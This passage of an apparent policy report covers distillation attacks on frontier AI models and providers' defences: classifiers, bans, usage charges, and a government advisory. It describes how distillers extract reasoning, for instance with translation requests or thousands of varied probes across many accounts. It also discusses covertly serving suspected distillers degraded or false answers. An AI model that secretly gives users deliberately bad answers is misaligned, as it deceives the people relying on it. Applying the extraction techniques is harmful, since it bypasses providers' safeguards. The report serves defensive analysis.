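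A topic limit removes the most relevant examples, but a student model can still learn general reasoning skills that transfer to the restricted topics. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. A student that learns to plan, check its work and use tools from ordinary programming tasks can apply those skills to hacking.

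Honest users also lose access, because someone defending a company's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic describes the same problem in biology, where its staff could not reliably infer users' intentions from highly technical requests. It concludes that the safest way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Similar programmes for security work would restore access for professionals who can prove their role, but independent researchers and small companies might find it harder to qualify.

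A provider could instead give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, or plant false data in the responses. The fake tool definitions in Claude Code are one known example. Hiding the safeguard helps because an attacker who can see when it triggers can experiment until it doesn't. Anthropic used invisible safeguards for some requests to Fable 5 at launch, saying it could target them more narrowly and release them sooner than visible ones. In June it replaced them with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 and apologised, calling its first choice "the wrong tradeoff".

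The same objection applies to decoys for distillers. An honest customer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately bad answer may put it into a contract or a program without knowing that anything is wrong.

### The October claim of a 90 to 99% cut

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence:

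- **Control of reasoning data.** Besides the restrictions on encrypted reasoning described above, older models cannot read reasoning that newer models wrote.
- **A two-stage classifier.** It blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- **Costs for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

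Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. At the average account's rate during Alibaba's peak, an account banned after two hours would have sent only about 70 requests, so a distiller would need about 700 accounts to collect 50,000 traces. The distiller could send requests faster before being banned, but a sudden burst is easier to spot. Fast bans therefore seem more useful than low daily caps, and they don't restrict honest heavy users unless the provider bans them by mistake.

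The charge for blocked requests is probably a smaller obstacle to distillers than the usage limits, which force them to find another account each time they reach one. In one case from the September report, a developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would extract Claude's reasoning. At the price the Cornell Tech group paid for GPT-5.4 mini's responses, the experiment would cost about $210. Even ten times that would be a trivial expense for a company that trains its own models.

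The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure leaves out other harvested data, such as answers, code and tool calls, which distillers can still collect. Anthropic presumably counted only the reasoning in responses to accounts it had identified as distillers, so the figure would also miss any extraction it didn't detect.

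The range is also wide enough to change the conclusion. If Zhipu's pipeline had lost 90% of its 770,609 exchanges, about 77,000 would have remained, which is still a large training set. A 99% loss would have left about 7,700, fewer than the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as enough in its risk report. In a campaign as large as Alibaba's, a 99% loss would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges.

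Anthropic also tested how much a student's performance drops when it is trained on summaries instead of full reasoning. 许 reports that a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed about 44% more tasks, a substantial loss. But without the student's score before distillation, it's unclear how much of the benefit of distillation the summaries removed.

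Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the methods will withstand new techniques. Some reduction is believable, because the new rules directly block several attacks that had worked. The size of the claimed reduction won't mean much without a longer record and preferably an outside check.

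This protection also blocks some honest customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, an agent that makes 50 requests in a task would have about a 5% chance of being blocked at least once if the errors were independent, but they probably cluster around people who ask for detailed explanations. Honest customers now also pay for the requests that are blocked.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and a meaningful amount of revenue. It acknowledges that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Anthropic has urged other developers and model-hosting platforms to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers will move to less protected models, as Zhipu did.

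### The government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advisory AA26-251A. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, reports that the agencies estimated the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

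The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is probably not fully independent of it, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities. Unlike the advisory, Anthropic's September report, published two days later, names Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. The advisory's phrase "millions of interactions" is cautious if Alibaba alone made 151 million, so the agencies may have used older or more conservative figures.

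Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google published a threat tracker on adversarial distillation earlier in 2026, and OpenAI has been raising the issue since early 2025.

### Whether distillation should be restricted

Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies' advisory recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. The Frontier Model Forum separates authorised from adversarial distillation. Under that distinction, the teacher model's owner decides which distillation is acceptable, and has an obvious reason to refuse competitors.

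Anthropic argues for restriction partly on safety grounds. A distilled model, it says, can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards that limit their use, and open release then spreads those abilities beyond anyone's control. It also argues that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips, because Chinese developers can get results from American models that they could not easily produce with their own computing power. Anthropic adds that the controls remain worthwhile because distillation at this scale also needs advanced chips. The safety argument is stronger, but it applies to any capable open model without safeguards, whether or not it was distilled.

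Among the accused companies, Moonshot issued a denial in July that covered only Kimi K3, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October accusation. Much of the case against restrictions would hold even if the accusations were true. Developers in many countries learn from one another's models. A broad ban could stop research such as the s1 project, or Nvidia's and Ai2's use of other developers' models, while a well-funded company kept distilling through a reseller.

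Existing intellectual property law gives providers little help. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that AI companies should not hold copyright in their models' outputs, since an AI system can't be an author and the companies did not write the text. Patents are also a poor fit because distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law could more plausibly protect a model that its developer keeps confidential, but a distiller typically uses only what the model returns to customers. A company that steals login credentials or pays with stolen cards may break other laws.

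In spring 2026 the US government pledged to counter distillation attacks. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, welcomed the gesture but doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers. Anthropic already refuses to sell to the companies it accuses, and those companies use false identities to buy access, so a further prohibition would deter them only if it carried penalties that reached them or their resellers.
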